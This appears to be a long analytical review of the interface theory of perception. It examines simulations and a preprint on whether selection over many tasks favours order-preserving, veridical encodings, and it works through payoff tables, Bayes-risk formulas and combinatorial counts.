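The first factor is the width of the payoff curves. The concentration averaged 15 in the first experiment and 1 in the second, where Berke and colleagues wanted broad curves to study large overlaps. At a concentration of 15, a curve in the middle of the range has a standard deviation of about 1.4 resources, so only a few neighbouring resources are worth much.

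To test the effect of width, we can keep the peaks at 4 and 8 but set each task's payoff to 3 at its peak, 2 one step away, 1 two steps away and 0 beyond that. This reduces the overlap from 0.375 to 0.11, so the tasks are more distinct by Berke and colleagues' measure. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Resources in one colour | Resources in the other | Broad payoffs | Narrow payoffs |
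|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6 to 11 | 3.45 | 1.50 |
| 3 to 5 | all the rest | 3.29 | 1.59 |
| 4 to 8 | all the rest | 2.93 | 1.17 |

With narrow payoffs, the even split loses to an interface tuned to one of the two tasks. Three resources hold nearly all the value for the first task, and an agent that reserves a colour for them gains more on that task than it loses on the other. The encoding in the last row, which tracks the average of the two payoffs, does badly in both cases. Two very different tasks can therefore be enough to favour the even split when their payoffs are broad, as in the second experiment, but a small overlap between the tasks does not guarantee this.

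The second factor is chance. If the peaks are spread at random over eleven resources, any three neighbouring resources should contain about 27 per cent of them. With five tasks, the actual share will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, so some small group of resources will often matter far more than the others, and an encoding that singles it out will win. The typical deviation falls to about 3 points with 200 tasks and 1 point with 2,000. Since the best encodings differ in fitness by only a few per cent, it makes sense that 200 tasks gave a mixed result and 2,000 a nearly uniform one. There are also about 2,000 interfaces and only a couple of dozen order-preserving encodings, so a small and uneven set of tasks is likely to suit one of the interfaces best.

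If this is right, the number of tasks mattered because the tasks in each run were fixed, and only a large set covered the range evenly. A later rerun in Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, supports this explanation. It drew new tasks in every generation, and populations with one task per generation ended up with about the same average error as those with 1,000. An animal would then not need thousands of goals at once for selection to favour an order-preserving encoding, as long as its lineage met tasks that rewarded different parts of the range. Thousands of goals would not help if they all rewarded the same part.

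### How hard the test was

Berke and colleagues argue that their result is even more striking because they had biased their simulations against veridical encodings in at least four ways. These four handicaps do work against veridical encodings, but less than they suggest.

They left out payoffs that only rise or only fall. Animals presumably have some goals of this kind, and each would have favoured an order-preserving encoding without any help from other tasks. Leaving them out made the simulations less favourable to such an encoding, but it also means the result can't be attributed to those payoffs.

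The simulations also drew the tasks at random instead of using distinct ones, which slowed the move towards order-preserving encodings, as the second experiment shows. But the sampling also helped that move, because peaks were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so a large set of tasks was bound to cover it evenly. Suppose every peak lay between resources 4 and 8 and only the peak itself gave a reward. An agent that saw 4 to 8 in one colour and both ends in the other would get the reward in 19 per cent of rounds, against 17 per cent for an agent with an even split. More tasks of the same kind would not change this. The simulations don't address whether the goals of real animals are spread out or bunched together, which is an empirical question.

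The third handicap is that most possible encodings are not veridical, though this is not much of an obstacle over 1,500 generations. Berke and colleagues count 24 veridical encodings and 2,024 non-veridical ones. A direct count of the rows with at most one change of colour gives 22 (twenty with a single change and two that are all one colour). Either way, about 99 per cent of the starting population is non-veridical. A population of 1,000 random agents should still include about eleven with order-preserving encodings, and an encoding with a steady advantage of 4 or 5 per cent can spread from a single agent to almost the whole population in a few hundred generations, provided that it isn't lost by bad luck at the start.

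Finally, they say that mutations were about ten times as likely to produce a non-veridical encoding as a veridical one, even when the parent was veridical. For a veridical parent, that ratio is too high. Whichever of the 22 rows the parent has, two of the eleven possible single switches leave an order-preserving row and nine do not, so the ratio is 4.5 to 1. Only about 1 per cent of offspring have any mutation, so mutation makes fewer than one in a hundred of a veridical agent's offspring non-veridical.

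Berke and colleagues add in a note that interface encodings may face a further disadvantage in real brains. The model assumes that all encodings require equal resources, but an order-preserving encoding with two percepts needs only one threshold, while an interface needs at least two. If thresholds take significant resources to build or maintain, real selection would favour order-preserving encodings more than the simulation does.

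Other parts of the design favoured veridicality. The agents always knew their current payoff function and responded to it perfectly, and they could not change their encoding to suit the task. Neighbouring resources also had similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that without this similarity, no encoding would have had an advantage over any other. They took most of these features from the interface theory's own simulations or argued for them separately, so the test was not rigged, but its result depends on these features more than on any of the four handicaps.

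### What a single cut tells an animal

In these simulations, an encoding counts as veridical if it divides one dimension into two unbroken stretches. With such an encoding, the frog would see fresher pools as red and saltier ones as green. All the pools in the fresher half would look the same, including pairs whose payoffs differ on most of the frog's tasks.

The winning encodings are no more detailed than the interfaces they replace. Eleven resources make 55 pairs. Splitting the resources between two colours as evenly as possible merges 10 pairs among the five in one colour and 15 among the six in the other, which leaves 30 pairs that an agent can tell apart. An interface with three reds, five greens and three reds also leaves 30. Because no two-colour encoding can exceed 30, adding tasks changed which pairs the agents could tell apart but could not change the number by much. The simulations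 therefore show that varied tasks can favour grouping neighbours together over grouping resources by payoff, but they cannot show that varied tasks lead to finer perception.

With more colours, the same criterion would be weaker than it seems. An agent with an injective encoding, which gives each of the eleven resources its own colour, would pass however the colours were shuffled, because a single resource is always an unbroken stretch. Berke and colleagues say in a note that the qualitative pattern does not depend on the exact number of resources, colours, agents or rounds, so the result is probably not specific to eleven resources and two colours.

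Real objects vary in many ways at once, but Berke and colleagues address this case with an argument rather than a simulation. They imagine resources with two features, such as salinity and temperature, and an agent that sorts each feature into two categories. If the agent has many more tasks than perceptual dimensions, it cannot devote a dimension to each task, and they expect its percepts to follow the features themselves, as they did when resources had only one feature. If it has more dimensions than tasks, each dimension could become an interface for one task or a few. On this view, the result depends on the number of tasks relative to the number of perceptual dimensions. An animal with 2,000 goals and thousands of specialised detectors might then be closer to the single-task runs than to the runs with 2,000 tasks.

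## Which distinctions many tasks preserve

Simulations with only two colours cannot show how many states selection would keep distinct if many percepts were available. Dalla Riva addresses that question with a mathematical theory based on the idea, from multi-task machine learning, that a representation shared by several tasks must preserve all the information required for each task.

Dalla Riva is the preprint's only author and posted it on the EcoEvoRxiv server on 5 March 2026. The server lists one version and no public comments. The central theorem is short enough to check by hand. The simulations are harder to check, although the code is public.

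### Task distance and Bayes risk

The model has N world states, each with probability π(w) > 0, and an encoding with at most M percepts, where M is the animal's capacity. A task f gives each state a payoff, and the task distribution μ weights tasks by how often they arise and how much they matter. As in the simulations by Berke and colleagues, the encoding stays the same for every task and only the readout changes.

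The animal in this model estimates payoffs instead of choosing between options. It has a percept, knows its current task, and guesses what the state in front of it is worth. If errors count by their square, its best guess is the average payoff of all the states that share the percept, weighted by their probability. Bayes risk is the expected squared error that remains. For an encoding p and a single task f,

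R(p, f) = Σₓ π(Cₓ) · Var(f | Cₓ),

where Cₓ is the set of states that produce percept x, π(Cₓ) is the probability of that set, and Var(f | Cₓ) is the variance of the payoffs within it. The average of R(p, f) over the task distribution is the overall risk, R(p).

Task distance is the average squared difference between the payoffs of two states:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E_μ[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²].

A task distribution separates two states if this number is above zero, which happens when tasks of positive weight give them different payoffs. An encoding is ecologically veridical if every pair it merges has a task distance of zero. (Strictly, it is the square root, σ, that behaves like an ordinary distance, except that two different states can be at distance zero.)

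For example, the four pools have payoffs of 0, 10, 10 and 0 for eggs and 10, 10, 0 and 0 for food. If the frog spends half its time on each task, the distances are as follows.

| Pools | Squared difference for eggs | Squared difference for food | Task distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 and 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
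| 3 and 4 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Every pair is separated, and the smallest distance is 50.

Hoffman and Singh guessed that a shared encoding would be a kind of best fit to its payoff functions, like a regression line. A standard identity splits task distance into the square of the average payoff difference plus the variance of that difference across tasks. An encoding fitted to average payoffs uses only the first term. Pools 1 and 3 have equal average payoffs, so the first term is zero and their whole distance of 100 comes from the variance.

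### The cost of merging two states

Suppose we draw two values independently from the same distribution. The expected square of the gap between them is twice the variance, so the variance of a set of payoffs is half the average squared difference over all its pairs. Applying this to the states behind each percept, averaging over tasks and weighting each percept by its probability gives the pairwise risk formula. With each pair counted once, it is

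R(p) = Σₓ [1/π(Cₓ)] · Σ π(w₁) π(w₂) σ²(w₁, w₂),

where the inner sum runs over the pairs of states that share percept x.

The main theorem follows because no term in the sum can be negative. The risk is therefore zero exactly when every merged pair has a task distance of zero, meaning that the encoding is ecologically veridical. Such an encoding needs at least one percept for each group of states that the animal's tasks do not separate. Dalla Riva writes k for the number of these groups. If the tasks separate every pair, k equals N and only an injective encoding has zero risk. The labels given to the percepts do not affect the risk, because the formula depends only on which states share a percept.

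When the tasks separate every pair, there is also a minimum cost for merging. One merged pair adds π(w₁)π(w₂)σ²(w₁, w₂)/π(Cₓ) to the risk. Neither probability can be lower than π_min, the probability of the rarest state. The distance can't be lower than δ, the smallest distance between any two states, and π(Cₓ) can't exceed 1. So any encoding that merges anything has

R(p) ≥ π_min² · δ.

For the pools, this bound is 1/16 × 50, or 3.125. Merging only pools 1 and 2 causes a loss of (1/4 × 1/4)/(1/2) × 50, or 6.25. The bound is low because it allows for the merged states having a total probability of 1. If all N states are equally likely, the smallest loss from a merger is δ/2N, while the bound is only δ/N². The bound is half the true minimum with four states, but it is too low by a factor of 5.5 with eleven, which matters for the simulations.

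The first half of the theorem is close to a definition, since an estimate based on a percept can be exact only if all the states that produce the percept are worth the same. One could object that the theory assumes the veridicality it is meant to derive, because its task distribution already distinguishes the states. Dalla Riva answers that the theorem is conditional and that the separations are facts about an animal's ecology that have to be measured, just as the positions of masses have to be measured before Newtonian mechanics can be applied to them. That is a fair answer, but it means we can't use the theorem to work out how much any real species distinguishes until somebody measures that species' payoffs. The preprint contains no such measurements.

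Estimation is also a demanding standard. The zero-risk condition is the same for any scoring rule under which the most accurate estimate always scores best. But a frog that lays its eggs in any pool worth more than 5 loses nothing by confusing pools worth 8 and 10, even though merging them gives a positive Bayes risk for estimation. Ecological veridicality is enough for acting well on every task, but an animal that makes only coarse decisions can act well with fewer distinctions.

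### Too few percepts

If an animal has fewer percepts than its tasks require, every encoding merges some states that the tasks separate, so ecological veridicality is impossible. The best remaining encoding divides the states among the available percepts with the least loss in task performance. Finding it resembles k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting points into a fixed number of groups whose members lie close together. Here, closeness is measured by task distance, not by the states' positions in the world.

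With two percepts for the four pools, the possibilities are these.

| Which pools share a percept | Bayes risk |
|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 12.5 |
| 1 with 4, and 2 with 3 | 12.5 |
| Any three together, one alone | 16.7 |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 25 |
| All four together (no information) | 25 |

The interface for feeding, which also preserves the order of salinity, ties with the interface for egg-laying for the lowest risk. The encoding in the fourth row distinguishes four of the six pairs of pools, more than some encodings with a lower risk. But it is useless for either task, because each of its percepts covers one pool that is good for that task and one that is bad.

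The tie depends on the two tasks having equal weight. If egg-laying has weight q, the first encoding has a loss of 25q and the second a loss of 25(1 − q). At q = 0.9, the losses are 22.5 and 2.5. A frog with one dominant task and too few percepts for all its tasks should therefore have an interface suited to the dominant one. Dalla Riva's example is a raptor that lives mainly by hunting, which should distinguish movements finely even if it then distinguishes the textures of still objects less well.

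The evidence that evolving populations follow this rule is weak. In one set of runs, Dalla Riva raised the weight of one region of the world from equal to another's to 100 times as large. That region tended to gain percepts, but the effect was small and most of the error bars overlapped. The evolved encodings also had an average risk 0.032 above that of the best division the search found, a large gap given that the risks were only a few hundredths.

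The theory assumes a fixed number of percepts and does not account for the resources each one requires. It can identify the best use of eleven percepts, but determining whether selection would favor having the eleventh requires a separate calculation.

Bayes risk also doesn't always rank encodings as foraging would. The three-percept encoding tuned to average payoff, which merges only pools 1 and 3, has a risk of 12.5, the same as the best two-percept encodings. But a frog choosing between two random pools earns more with the three percepts than with either two-percept interface. Berke and colleagues scored agents on what they chose, so a result about risk applies only approximately to their simulations.

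### What another task adds

Adding a task never removes a distinction. After T equally weighted tasks, the distance between two states is the average of T squared differences. With one more task, it becomes

σ²_{T+1} = [T · σ²_T + (f_{T+1}(w₁) − f_{T+1}(w₂))²] / (T + 1),

which is above zero whenever σ²_T was. The number of groups that an encoding has to keep apart can therefore stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall, and Dalla Riva calls its rise a graded cascade. For the four pools, the number is 1 if the frog has no tasks, 2 if it only lays eggs, and 4 once it also has to eat. A third task could not bring it down again.

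Adding tasks can still make a distinction less important. The distance between pools 1 and 2 is 100 when egg-laying is the only task, but it falls to 50 when the frog also feeds, because the pools are equally good for food. Dalla Riva writes at one point that adding tasks can only increase the distance. That is true of the sum of the squared differences, but fitness in the model depends on their average, which can fall. If only one of the frog's 100 equally weighted tasks distinguished the two pools, their distance would be 1, and merging them would lower fitness by 0.125 instead of 6.25. An ecologically veridical encoding would still have to separate the pools, but selection would only weakly favor separating them.

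The number of tasks can also understate how many distinctions they preserve, because a single task may separate every state. A bell curve that peaks at a salinity of exactly 50 gives 30 and 70 the same payoff. If the peak moves to 50.3, no two whole-number salinities have equal payoffs, so this one task already requires an injective encoding. More generally, if a task's payoffs come from a continuous distribution over all possible sets of N values, it separates all the states with probability 1. Dalla Riva therefore argues that a gradual rise requires tasks with more structure, such as the beta curves that Berke and colleagues used.

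A randomly drawn beta curve almost never gives two of its eleven strips exactly the same area, so by the strict definition one such task separates all eleven resources. As tasks are added, the number of pairs whose distance is large enough to matter can still rise gradually. The size of the distances is therefore a better guide to selection than the number of distinctions. This also makes the contrast less sharp between one task, which leaves states free to merge, and many tasks, which do not.

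An animal meets only a sample of its possible tasks. Dalla Riva derives a number of tasks large enough that, at any chosen confidence level, every encoding that merges separated states will show a positive error on the sample. For the four pools at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 4,400 tasks. But the frog needs only one egg-laying task and one feeding task, and six random draws will include both about 97 per cent of the time. In the preprint, Dalla Riva presents the formula as a deliberately pessimistic guarantee that the required number doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states. It doesn't estimate how many tasks a real animal would need.

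### Selection and mutation

To turn risk into evolution, Dalla Riva gives an encoding an expected fitness of

W(p) = T · (C − R(p)),

where T is now the number of tasks in each generation and C is a constant large enough to keep fitness above zero. Price's equation, a general accounting identity for evolutionary change, splits the change in any average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. With risk as the trait, selection changes the population's average risk R̄ in one generation by

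−Var(R)/(C − R̄).

Selection therefore lowers the average risk as long as the encodings in the population differ in risk. The rest of the change in average risk comes from mutation, which can offset some of the decrease.

The identity covers one generation at a time. For longer periods, the preprint uses quasispecies theory, a mathematical account of populations under steady selection and mutation. If mutation can eventually turn any encoding into any other, a very large population settles into the same mixture of encodings whichever ones it starts with. When mutation is rare, that mixture clusters around the encoding with the lowest risk. Real development may rule out some mutations between encodings. Encodings then fall into groups that a lineage cannot leave by mutation, and a population ends up in the fittest group that its founders' descendants can reach. In a small numerical example,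 a population that started in the worse of two such groups stayed there with a higher risk. A lineage could therefore fail to acquire a distinction that would benefit it.

An exact calculation with four states supports the theory in the absence of sampling noise. When there were enough percepts for the tasks, at least 93 per cent of the population ended up with ecologically veridical encodings. With too few percepts, the population settled on the encodings with the smallest loss.

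The larger simulations had 11 states and 11 percepts, so each state could have its own percept. Populations of 500 agents evolved for 5,000 generations, with 30 runs per condition. Six families of tasks differed in how evenly they separated the states. In four of them, each state had a list of features, and each task was a random weighted sum of those features. The weights varied equally in all directions in one of these four families. In the other three, they varied 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much in the most variable direction as in the least. The last two families used wide and narrow beta curves.

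| Task family | Smallest task distance | Agents with an injective encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, even | 1.00 | about 63% |
| Weighted sums, 10 to 1 | 0.22 | about 17% |
| Beta curves, wide | 0.049 | near zero |
| Weighted sums, 100 to 1 | 0.026 | near zero |
| Beta curves, narrow | 0.009 | about 1% |
| Weighted sums, 1,000 to 1 | 0.003 | near zero |

A random encoding would be injective only 0.014 per cent of the time, so selection clearly affected the first two families. The order of the results also fits the theory, because full injectivity requires selection to keep even the closest pair distinct.

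Mutation keeps producing mergers, and selection removes them more slowly the less they reduce fitness. Dalla Riva estimates that selection can maintain a distinction if its task distance exceeds about 2Cε/π_min², where ε is the mutation rate, and puts this threshold at 0.48 for these runs. The preprint is inconsistent about which families pass. It says in one place that only the even family does, and in another that the 10-to-1 family does too, although that family's smallest distance is 0.22. The problem is probably that the bound is loose. If we replace it with the actual loss from merging two of eleven equally likely states, the threshold falls to about 0.09. This puts the 10-to-1 family above the threshold and the wide beta curves below it, which matches the results.

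Mutation may explain why even the best family stopped at 63 per cent. A threshold of 0.48 implies that Cε is about 0.002. In the even family, one merger raises risk by about 1/22 and so lowers fitness by a fraction s = 1/(22C). An injective encoding uses all eleven percepts, so changing any one state's percept creates a merger. If each state's percept mutates at rate ε, this happens in a fraction U = 11ε of offspring. By a standard result, the share of unmutated agents is near e^(−U/s). Here U/s is about 0.48, which gives 62 per cent. Recent mutants can therefore account for nearly all of the remaining 37 per cent, so we need not suppose that selection had stopped opposing mergers.

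The even family's success provides no evidence about whether order is preserved. All 55 distances between its states are close to 1, so each state is about as different from its neighbours as from any other state.

All six families ended with a low average risk, between 0.01 and 0.05, but the even family had the highest, even though it had by far the most injective agents. In the uneven families, some states had nearly the same payoff on every task, so agents could merge them with almost no loss of payoff. In the even family every merger caused a large loss, so the minority of mutants raised the average. An animal that rarely makes a serious mistake may therefore still merge many states that its tasks separate. Its low risk does show that these mergers hardly matter to it, which for many purposes is more useful to know than whether it passes a test that counts the smallest and largest confusions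 equally.

### Fixed tasks and fresh tasks

Within each family, the share of injective agents was about the same whether a generation faced one task or hundreds. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, by contrast, the number of tasks made a large difference.

The likely reason is again that Dalla Riva drew new tasks each generation, while each older run kept one set throughout. Even with one task at a time, a lineage in the newer simulations faced 5,000 different tasks over 5,000 generations. In that respect, the one-task condition was closer to the older runs with 2,000 tasks than to those with one.

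The fitness formula leads to the same conclusion. An encoding's expected share of the next generation depends on its fitness relative to the average, (C − R(p))/(C − R̄), in which T cancels out. With fresh tasks, T therefore affects only how noisy selection is from one generation to the next. If the tasks come from a fixed set, however, R(p) has to be calculated on that set, so the set's size matters.

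Resampling is therefore enough to explain why task count had so little effect in the newer simulations. It is less certain that resampling accounts for the whole difference between the two studies, because nobody has changed that feature alone. The models also differ in whether they reward accurate estimates or good choices, and in what counts as success. Only the newer model has a baseline, the constant C, which softens the effect of an unlucky generation. Running the newer model with a fixed set of tasks, or the older one with fresh tasks, would test the effect of resampling directly.

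The reported numbers from the rerun with two percepts and beta curves don't show the shift that Berke and colleagues found, although Dalla Riva presents the rerun as reproducing it. Average risk fell from one task to two, rose part of the way back and then levelled off. Elsewhere in the preprint, Dalla Riva explains that the number of tasks does not change the final level. The theory predicts that the best encoding will change as a fixed set of tasks grows, but the rerun did not use a fixed set.

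### The single-task case

The preprint also claims to recover Hoffman's result as the special case of one task. An interface that merges exactly the states with equal payoffs has zero risk on that task. If there are enough percepts to give each state its own, an injective encoding also has zero risk, so the interface has no risk advantage even with a single task.

Dalla Riva acknowledges this and attributes the success of interfaces to mutation among equally fit encodings. If egg-laying is the only task and the frog has four percepts for the four pools, 84 of the 256 possible encodings have zero risk. Only 24 of those are injective, and the other 60 merge at least one pair of pools. Encodings that merge pools also tend to survive mutation better, because a change to an unused percept does no harm. A population could therefore drift towards merging states with equal payoffs, even though no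 agent would gain by it.

Mark and colleagues found that their interface earned more than an order-preserving encoding with equally many percepts. This advantage is real, but it is not drift of this kind, and the theory can explain it through its account of limited capacity. With two percepts and only the egg-laying task, the interface for the four pools has a risk of 0, while the best order-preserving encoding has a risk of 16.7. The agent with 100 percepts also fits this account, since it earned more than the interface as long as information had no cost.

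Dalla Riva describes the theorem that fitness beats truth as a contest between encodings, but the two strategies that Prakash and colleagues compared share one encoding. The animals in the newer theory always average over the possible states, as the Fitness-only strategy does. The theory doesn't include the Truth strategy, so its one-task case cannot reproduce the theorem. The one-task case doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because in this model each percept of an injective encoding has only one possible cause, and the two strategies then make the same choices.

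## When many tasks preserve order and similarity

In Dalla Riva's theory, an encoding does better if it keeps states apart, but it doesn't matter which percept stands for which state. If a frog has eleven percepts for eleven salinities, there are 11!, or about 40 million, ways to give each salinity its own percept, and all of them have zero Bayes risk. Now suppose the percepts are ordered, as sensations of loudness are from soft to loud. Only two of the encodings match that order to salinity, one running upwards and the other downwards. Most of the others are like a thermometer with its marks shuffled, where each temperature still has its own mark but the marks no longer show that 20 degrees is closer to 21 than to 90.

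People who call perception veridical usually want it to get order and similarity right. They think that stronger sounds seem louder and that places close together look close together. Perception could distinguish states of the world without preserving these relations, so the argument from many tasks needs a further step.

### Order in a single payoff function

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a paper that Hoffman and Singh co-wrote, count perception as veridical only to the extent that it is a homomorphism. A homomorphism is a mapping that carries a structure from one set over to another. If the structure is a total order, in which any two states can be ranked, the condition on an encoding p is that

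w₁ ≤ w₂ implies p(w₁) ≤ p(w₂)

for every pair of states. A mapping that reverses the order throughout also counts. Their example is loudness, which grows roughly as the 0.67th power of sound amplitude for a tone of 3,000 hertz. Doubling the amplitude makes the tone only about 1.6 times as loud, but the ranking survives.

A homomorphism of this kind may represent different states as the same. If all pools look alike to a frog, its perception still fully satisfies the condition, so an encoding can preserve order without distinguishing any states.

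Prakash and colleagues ask what share of payoff functions are homomorphisms, that is, functions that preserve a given structure. Selection on a single task favours preserving a structure only if the payoff function preserves it, so they treat this share as the probability of perceiving the structure veridically.

With n world states and m possible payoffs there are mⁿ payoff functions. Prakash and colleagues discard those that never reach the highest payoff, which leaves mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ. The number of these that only rise or only fall, with ties allowed, is given as

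2 · C(n + m − 2, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With three states and three payoffs, there are 27 possible functions, and 19 of them reach the top payoff. Six of those 19 never fall as the state increases: 113, 123, 133, 223, 233 and 333. Six never rise, but 333 is in both groups, so the correct total is 11 rather than the 12 the formula gives. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the share of these functions still shrinks towards zero as n grows, whether m stays fixed or grows at the same rate. The corrected counts are as follows.

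| States and payoff values | Functions that reach the top payoff | Those that preserve or reverse order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 4 | 175 | 39 | 22% |
| 5 | 2,101 | 139 | 7% |
| 11 | about 185 billion | 369,511 | 0.0002% |

Prakash and colleagues prove similar limits for three other structures. Each result bears less directly on the argument from many tasks, for a different reason.

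One proof uses permutation groups, the mathematics of rearranging a set, to represent symmetry. In this proof, there are as many payoffs as states. According to the proof, a payoff function then preserves the structure only if it gives every state a different payoff or gives them all the same one. So an encoding with a separate percept for each state preserves the structure however we shuffle its labels. A single payoff function rarely separates all the states, but many tasks together can, which is enough to restore this structure.

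Another result covers cyclic groups, in which the states form a ring, as compass directions do. The number of functions that preserve a ring is the greatest common divisor of n and m, so it is 5 when both are 5 and 1 when they are 5 and 4. But the theorem also requires the payoffs to form a ring, with the lowest payoff one step above the highest. Payoffs are not arranged this way, so the failure of payoff functions to preserve a ring is weak evidence about perception.

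The last result is about measurable spaces, which specify the events that can have probabilities. Suppose that four states come in two pairs and that the world's structure does not divide either pair. If there are four possible payoffs and each counts as a separate event, a payoff function passes only if it gives both members of a pair the same payoff. Of the 175 functions, 7 do this. If the world's structure separates every state, all payoff functions pass, but the theorem excludes that case.

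### Several functions at once

All four theorems consider one payoff function at a time, but several functions together can preserve an order that none of them preserves alone. Suppose a frog has two goals and five equally likely pools, numbered from the freshest to the saltiest. For one goal the pools are worth 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and for the other 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. Each function rises and then falls, so neither is a homomorphism of the order. The first also gives pools 1 and 3 the same payoff, so it doesn't distinguish them.

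If the frog spends half its time on each goal, every pair of neighbouring pools has a task distance of 1, and every other pair has a distance of at least 2. Someone who knew only the payoffs could recover the original line by linking the pools at distance 1, but couldn't tell which end was fresh. Task distance matches similarity less well over longer ranges, since pool 1 is slightly closer to pool 5 than to pool 4 by this measure.

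So although few payoff functions preserve order on their own, many of them together may still restore it. Whether they can depends on what the functions have in common, and two extreme cases show how much this matters.

### Random payoffs and thresholds

In the first case, each task gives each state an independent random payoff with variance v. The expected squared difference between the payoffs of any two states is 2v, so every pair has the same task distance. Merging two neighbouring states is therefore just as harmful as merging states at opposite ends of the scale.

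Suppose there are N equally likely states and one percept covers c of them. By the pairwise risk formula, that percept adds v(c − 1)/N to the risk. Adding this up over an encoding that uses M percepts gives

R = v(N − M)/N.

The risk depends on the number of percepts, not on which states each percept covers. With eleven resources and two colours, it is 9v/11 whether the colours divide the resources about evenly, separate one resource from the other ten, or alternate along the scale. A single task of this kind distinguishes every state, but adding more of them does not make selection favour an ordered encoding.

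Berke and colleagues predict that no encoding would then have an advantage. They are right about order, but the prediction is slightly too strong because their agents choose between options instead of estimating payoffs. When an agent chooses between two resources with normally distributed payoffs, an encoding that splits the resources evenly gains about 1.7 times as much over guessing as one that singles out one resource. Selection would therefore favour the 924 encodings that split the eleven resources five to six, and only four of those preserve order.

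In the second case, the tasks are thresholds. Each one pays 1 for every state above some cut and 0 for every state below it, and the N − 1 possible cuts are equally common. Two states get different payoffs only when the cut falls between them, so

σ²(i, j) = |i − j|/(N − 1).

Task distance is now the number of steps between two states, divided by the number of steps on the whole scale. For eleven resources, it is 0.1 between neighbours and 1 between the two ends. The tasks preserve similarity as well as order, since a pair twice as far apart on the scale is also twice as far apart in task distance.

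The same encodings perform very differently in the two cases. The table shows the share of squared error each encoding removes, compared with seeing all eleven resources in one colour.

| Two-colour encoding | Random payoffs | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 against 6 to 11 | 10% | 51% |
| 4 to 8 against both ends | 10% | 13% |
| Alternating colours | 10% | 2% |

Threshold tasks easily preserve order because each has a monotonic payoff. Suppose instead that each task has a payoff of 1 for three consecutive resources and 0 for the rest, and that we use only the seven ranges that leave out both ends of the scale, from 2–4 to 8–10. In the middle of the scale, task distance still grows with each step, up to three steps, and then levels off. But resources 1 and 11 always have a payoff of 0, so the distance between them is zero, and resource 2 is as close to 10 as it is to 4. These tasks arrange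 the resources in a ring instead of a line. Adding one task that rewards only the upper half of the scale separates the two ends again. Goals for which more is better may therefore separate the ends of a scale when no number of goals that reward only a middling amount can.

The two cases also show a tension between order and detail. Random payoffs carry no order, but they select strongly for telling all the states apart, because merging any two loses the same amount of payoff. With thresholds, merging two neighbours out of eleven states loses a tenth as much payoff as merging the two ends, and dividing the same scale into 101 states reduces this to a hundredth. The similarity between neighbours that makes an ordered encoding useful also leaves little benefit in telling them apart. This fits Dalla Riva's simulations, where only the tasks with nearly equal distances made most agents injective.

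### Where an order among percepts would help

Even threshold tasks favor order only in how an encoding groups the states. If there are enough percepts for each state to have its own, the shuffled thermometer still has zero risk, because the readout can attach the right response to each mark. Selection for order among the percepts themselves requires something the models leave out.

Noise in perception could favour an ordered arrangement of percepts. In the simulations, a given resource always produces the same percept. Suppose instead that eleven percepts lie in a row in the brain, and that an animal occasionally mistakes one for its neighbour. In threshold tasks, each mistake adds 0.1 to the expected squared error if the percepts are in the same order as the resource states, because it confuses two adjacent states, and 0.4 on average if they are in random order. With random payoffs, a mistake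 adds 2v in both cases, where v is the variance of the payoffs. An ordered arrangement therefore helps an animal with noisy perception only if its tasks preserve the order of the states.

The simulated agents also never have to learn their responses. An animal that must find a new threshold on a scale of eleven states could try the middle, discard half the scale and repeat, finding the threshold in at most four trials. If the labels were shuffled and the animal had no record of their order, it might have to try nearly every one. It could instead store the correct sequence in its readout, but then the animal as a whole would represent the order, even if its percepts did not.

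### Whether the order is put in by hand

Berke and colleagues restrict their conclusion to cases in which nearby resources have similar payoffs. They argue that this assumption must hold for any perceptual system, "almost by definition". If a physical dimension had no connection with fitness, they ask, "why perceive it in the first place?"

This defence conflates payoffs that depend on a dimension with payoffs that vary smoothly along it. Imagine ten shades of berry, each from a different plant, with nutritious and poisonous plants scattered at random along the range of shades. An animal would gain a great deal by telling the shades apart but nothing from knowing which shade lies between which, because neighbouring shades have unrelated payoffs. A dimension can be well worth perceiving even if its order is not worth preserving, so the defence needs some other reason to think that payoffs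 vary smoothly.

Without that support, the argument from many tasks could be called circular, because the simulations used smooth payoff curves and produced ordered percepts. Before those simulations, Prakash and colleagues had said that only strongly restrictive and "non-circular" assumptions about payoffs could rescue veridical perception. They defend counting all payoff functions equally as the only unbiased method. They say anyone who prefers another weighting must explain why the logic of natural selection dictates it, and they believe nobody can.

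But counting all functions equally is also an assumption. Before the functions that never reach the top payoff are discarded, it amounts to drawing each state's payoff independently of the others, as in the random-payoff case. Under this assumption, learning that frog eggs thrive at salinities of 49 and 51 would give us no reason to expect them to survive at 50. The disorder in the theorem therefore results from the equal count, just as the order in the simulations results from the chosen curves.

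Counting every payoff function equally also conflicts with the single-peaked payoffs that the interface theory relies on. If eleven states all have different payoffs, only 1,024 of the 40 million possible rankings, or about one in 39,000, rise to a single peak and then fall, even counting the two monotonic ones. That share goes to zero as states are added. If single-peaked payoffs are common in nature, the count is wrong to treat all rankings as equally likely. We don't have to derive the right weighting from the logic of natural selection, because payoffs depend on chemistry, physiology and the habits of other animals, which we can measure.

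Prakash and colleagues anticipate the milder claim that payoff functions are often close to preserving order. They answer that such functions will also be close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have, so selection would not favor the real one. This reply is strong for a single task but fails for varied tasks. A threshold between resources 5 and 6 is monotonic on 172,800 orderings of the eleven resources, including the true one, because the resources on each side of the threshold can be shuffled freely. But all ten thresholds together are monotonic on only two orderings, the true one and its reverse.

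The same point answers much of the charge of circularity. We can make any one payoff function smooth by sorting the states by payoff, so smoothness on a single task is no evidence about the world. But no single ordering will make many unrelated functions smooth at once. If an animal's payoffs for food, shelter, eggs and escape all change gradually along one ordering, that is a substantial fact about its tasks, and it could have been false. We could test for such an ordering using only the payoffs, by checking whether the task distances between states fit a line better than expected by chance.

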